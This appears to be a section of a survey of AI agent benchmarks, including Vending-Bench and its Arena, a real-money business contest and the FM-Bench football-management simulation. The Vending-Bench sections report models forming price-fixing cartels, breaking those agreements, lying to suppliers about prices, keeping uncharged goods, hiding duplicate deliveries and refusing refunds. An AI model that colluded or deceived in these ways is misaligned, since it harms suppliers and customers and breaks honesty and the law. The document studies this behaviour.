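A StarCraft program can't be revised during a game, but a model running a simulated business makes each decision itself and has to deal with the results. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives one model $500 and a vending machine in a simulated San Francisco. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices, restocks the machine and handles complaints. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business. The score is the model's bank balance after a simulated year. The run ends early if the model fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

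In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and compete for customers. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but each has its own score. TechFeed reports that in a July 2026 game the models knew their rivals were AI systems but not which ones, because each used a human pseudonym.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the newest results, from September 2026. Each model ran alone six times, and then all three competed against each other in four games.

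| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Competition lowered every agent's earnings. Sol won three of the four games. Opus 5.5 finished slightly ahead of Grok in the Arena, although it had earned less when run alone, but a gap of $164 over four games is too small to mean much. GPT-6 Astra earned the most when run alone, $15,515, but did not take part in these games. A year's run with Astra cost $810 in model fees, compared with $104 for Sol.

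#### Price-fixing

Several models have tried to avoid competition by agreeing on prices. In the July game, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch report cited by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

Each model could make more money by undercutting the others, at least until they noticed. Suppose 300 customers each buy one bottle from the cheapest machine. If all three models charge $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and makes $65. If Sol charged a cent less, it would sell all 300 and make $192. Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) puts Opus 5 first with $11,182, but that is its average from playing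 alone.

Models from the same company have differed in their willingness to fix prices. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel, or price-fixing group, in early 2026. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 did so less often than its predecessors and earned less. Opus 5 then proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, but Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it every time.

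In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start a cartel in the Arena. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time if the two models were equally inclined to collude. Andon Labs suggests that Fable 5 may have colluded more because it dealt with other agents more in general.

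#### Lying to suppliers

Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not fix prices, but all three lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. This excludes ordinary mistakes of memory, so suppliers probably received more false information than the count of lies shows.

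In one run, Opus 5.5 lowered the prices it had been paying by about 21% and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. In another, its supplier refused to give it a discount, so it told a competing supplier that it was already paying the discounted prices, and the competing supplier matched them. Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate deliveries, and it refused most customers' refund requests.

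Astra earned the most alone and never lied, so lying was not necessary for a high score. But the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether honesty costs money. Andon Labs could find out by running the same model with and without an explicit rule against lying. The company also tells the model that it will be judged only on its final bank balance, whereas a real shop owner would care about other things too, such as whether the agent broke the law.

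#### Real businesses

In December 2026 Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a contest that uses real money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 lost money. Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. According to Andon Labs' page for the contest, Fable's five businesses made 11 sales but lost an average of $203.

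An agent that did nothing would have won by breaking even. Ranking by profit makes sense over a year, but after 77 hours it mostly measures how little each agent spent. A longer contest would give advertising and reputation time to pay off.

### Twenty years of football management

*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) runs for 20 simulated years and includes far more competitors. Each model manages a football club in a league of 16. All clubs choose their first players from the same pool with the same budget. The model then trades players, negotiates contracts, invests in facilities and youth teams, and picks the line-up. Nobody knows a player's true ability, and scouts' estimates are biased. A club's board can dismiss its manager, who gets up to three restarts at a reduced score.

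The simulation stops 340 to 400 times for decisions. Each time, the model starts a new conversation and gets a status report and the notebook it has written. It can look up past facts, but its plans carry over only through the notebook.

For a club that completes the 20 years with positive totals, the score is

18 × ln(1 + H/60) + 10 × ln(1 + V/40) + 6 × ln(1 + S/80)

H is the club's honours points, with 100 for winning the league and 20 for finishing in the top four. V is the increase in the club's net worth and S is the value of its players, both in millions, adjusted for inflation and averaged over the last three seasons. Because of the logarithms, each repeated success adds less to the score. Counting only the 100 points for the title, a first championship adds 17.7 and an eleventh adds 1.6.

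#### Alone and against each other

In the solo version, a model faces 15 clubs run by fixed scripts. In the Arena, 15 models and one script compete in the same league. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Solo score | Solo rank | Arena score | Arena rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.9 | 1 | 76.3 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88.5 | 2 | 39.7 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 86.7 | 3 | 38.4 | 10 |
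| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.4 | 4 | 47.9 | 6 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 83.2 | 5 | 62.5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.2 | 9 | 52.1 | 3 |
| MiniMax M3 | 68.4 | 14 | 44.8 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.9 | 15 | 0.8 | 14 |

Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between the two versions is 0.58. Fable 5 won both, but otherwise a good solo score did not reliably predict how a model would do against live rivals. Some of the differences in rank may be due to luck, because the Arena results come from a single run and several models' solo scores varied by more than 10 points between runs.

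In the Arena, ten models won the league at least once, and the champion kept its title in only 2 of 19 seasons. In the solo version, each of the four highest-scoring clubs eventually began winning the title every season. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to rivals bidding for the leading club's players. Fable 5 won only four titles in the Arena. It finished mid-table in the middle years while it built up assets, which the scoring formula rewards.

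In one set of solo runs, early scores did not predict final rankings well. The rank correlation between the models' scores after five years and their final scores was 0.19, rising to 0.78 after 15 years. DeepSeek V4 Pro led after both five and ten years but finished 12th. Stopping after five years would have been much cheaper but would have ranked the models very differently.

#### What the better managers did

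Models that scored well tended to stop investing in slow projects near the end, when the projects no longer had time to pay off (rank correlation −0.58 between score and late investment). They also tended to keep less cash idle (−0.50) and renew contracts earlier (0.45). With 15 models, only the first correlation is statistically significant by the usual test, and it is no longer significant after correcting for the six kinds of behaviour examined. The number of tokens a model used was almost unrelated to its score.

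None of the models learned to judge prices well. A seller's hidden asking price rises after each rejected offer, so repeated low offers make a player more expensive. The typical model made 30 offers for each player it signed and Fable 5 made nine, while a script that could see the hidden prices needed one.

Models did not always follow the good plans they wrote down. Halfway through the Arena, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote that it should spend its idle cash on better players. It wrote much the same in year 19, but finished with about 2,100 million unspent.

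Six people also played the solo version for the first time. Four used up their restarts and were dismissed. The best scored 74.6 after ten hours, which would have placed 13th among the 15 models.

### What stays the same, and which findings recur

The contests control different things, so the same model can do well in one and badly in another without any contradiction.

| Contest | Held equal | Not held equal |
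|---|---|---|
| CATArena | Number of rounds, information after each round, scaffold in the main comparison | Strength of the opponents from round to round |
| Student tournament | Delivery problem and rules | Working time of students and models |
| StarSkirmish v0.2 | One hour, starting bot, 13 opponents | Scaffold, working time of human authors |
| Vending-Bench Arena | Location, length of the game | Rivals from one set of games to the next, cost of running each model |
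| FM-Bench Arena | Starting budget, scaffold, number of seasons | Tokens used, from about 19 million to 138 million |

StarSkirmish and the solo versions of the two business games are best for tracking models' progress, because their opponents or conditions don't improve along with the models. The two Arenas are better for studying how models respond to rivals. FM-Bench is the most useful for comparing the two situations, since the same models played both versions under nearly the same rules.

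Human-written programs came out ahead in CodeClash, the student tournament and StarSkirmish. In FM-Bench, where people managed a club without having played before, most models did better than most of the people. Preparation may therefore explain much of the human advantage in the programming contests. Nobody has yet run a fair test on these games, which would give programmers and models the same number of hours.

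Models also often failed to learn from evidence they already had. They misread game logs in CodeClash, made poor use of rivals' code in CATArena, and kept bidding too low in FM-Bench. In StarSkirmish, the leading models sought out opponents that were beating them, which is some evidence that newer models are better at this.

All the reported price-fixing comes from Andon Labs' business simulations, including Vending-Bench Arena, where the models can discuss prices by email. The programs in the coding contests have no such channel. In FM-Bench, clubs compete for players with sealed bids and the winning prices stay secret, so members of a cartel could not easily tell whether one of them had cheated. The absence of price-fixing there is weak evidence that a model would refuse to take part if given the chance.
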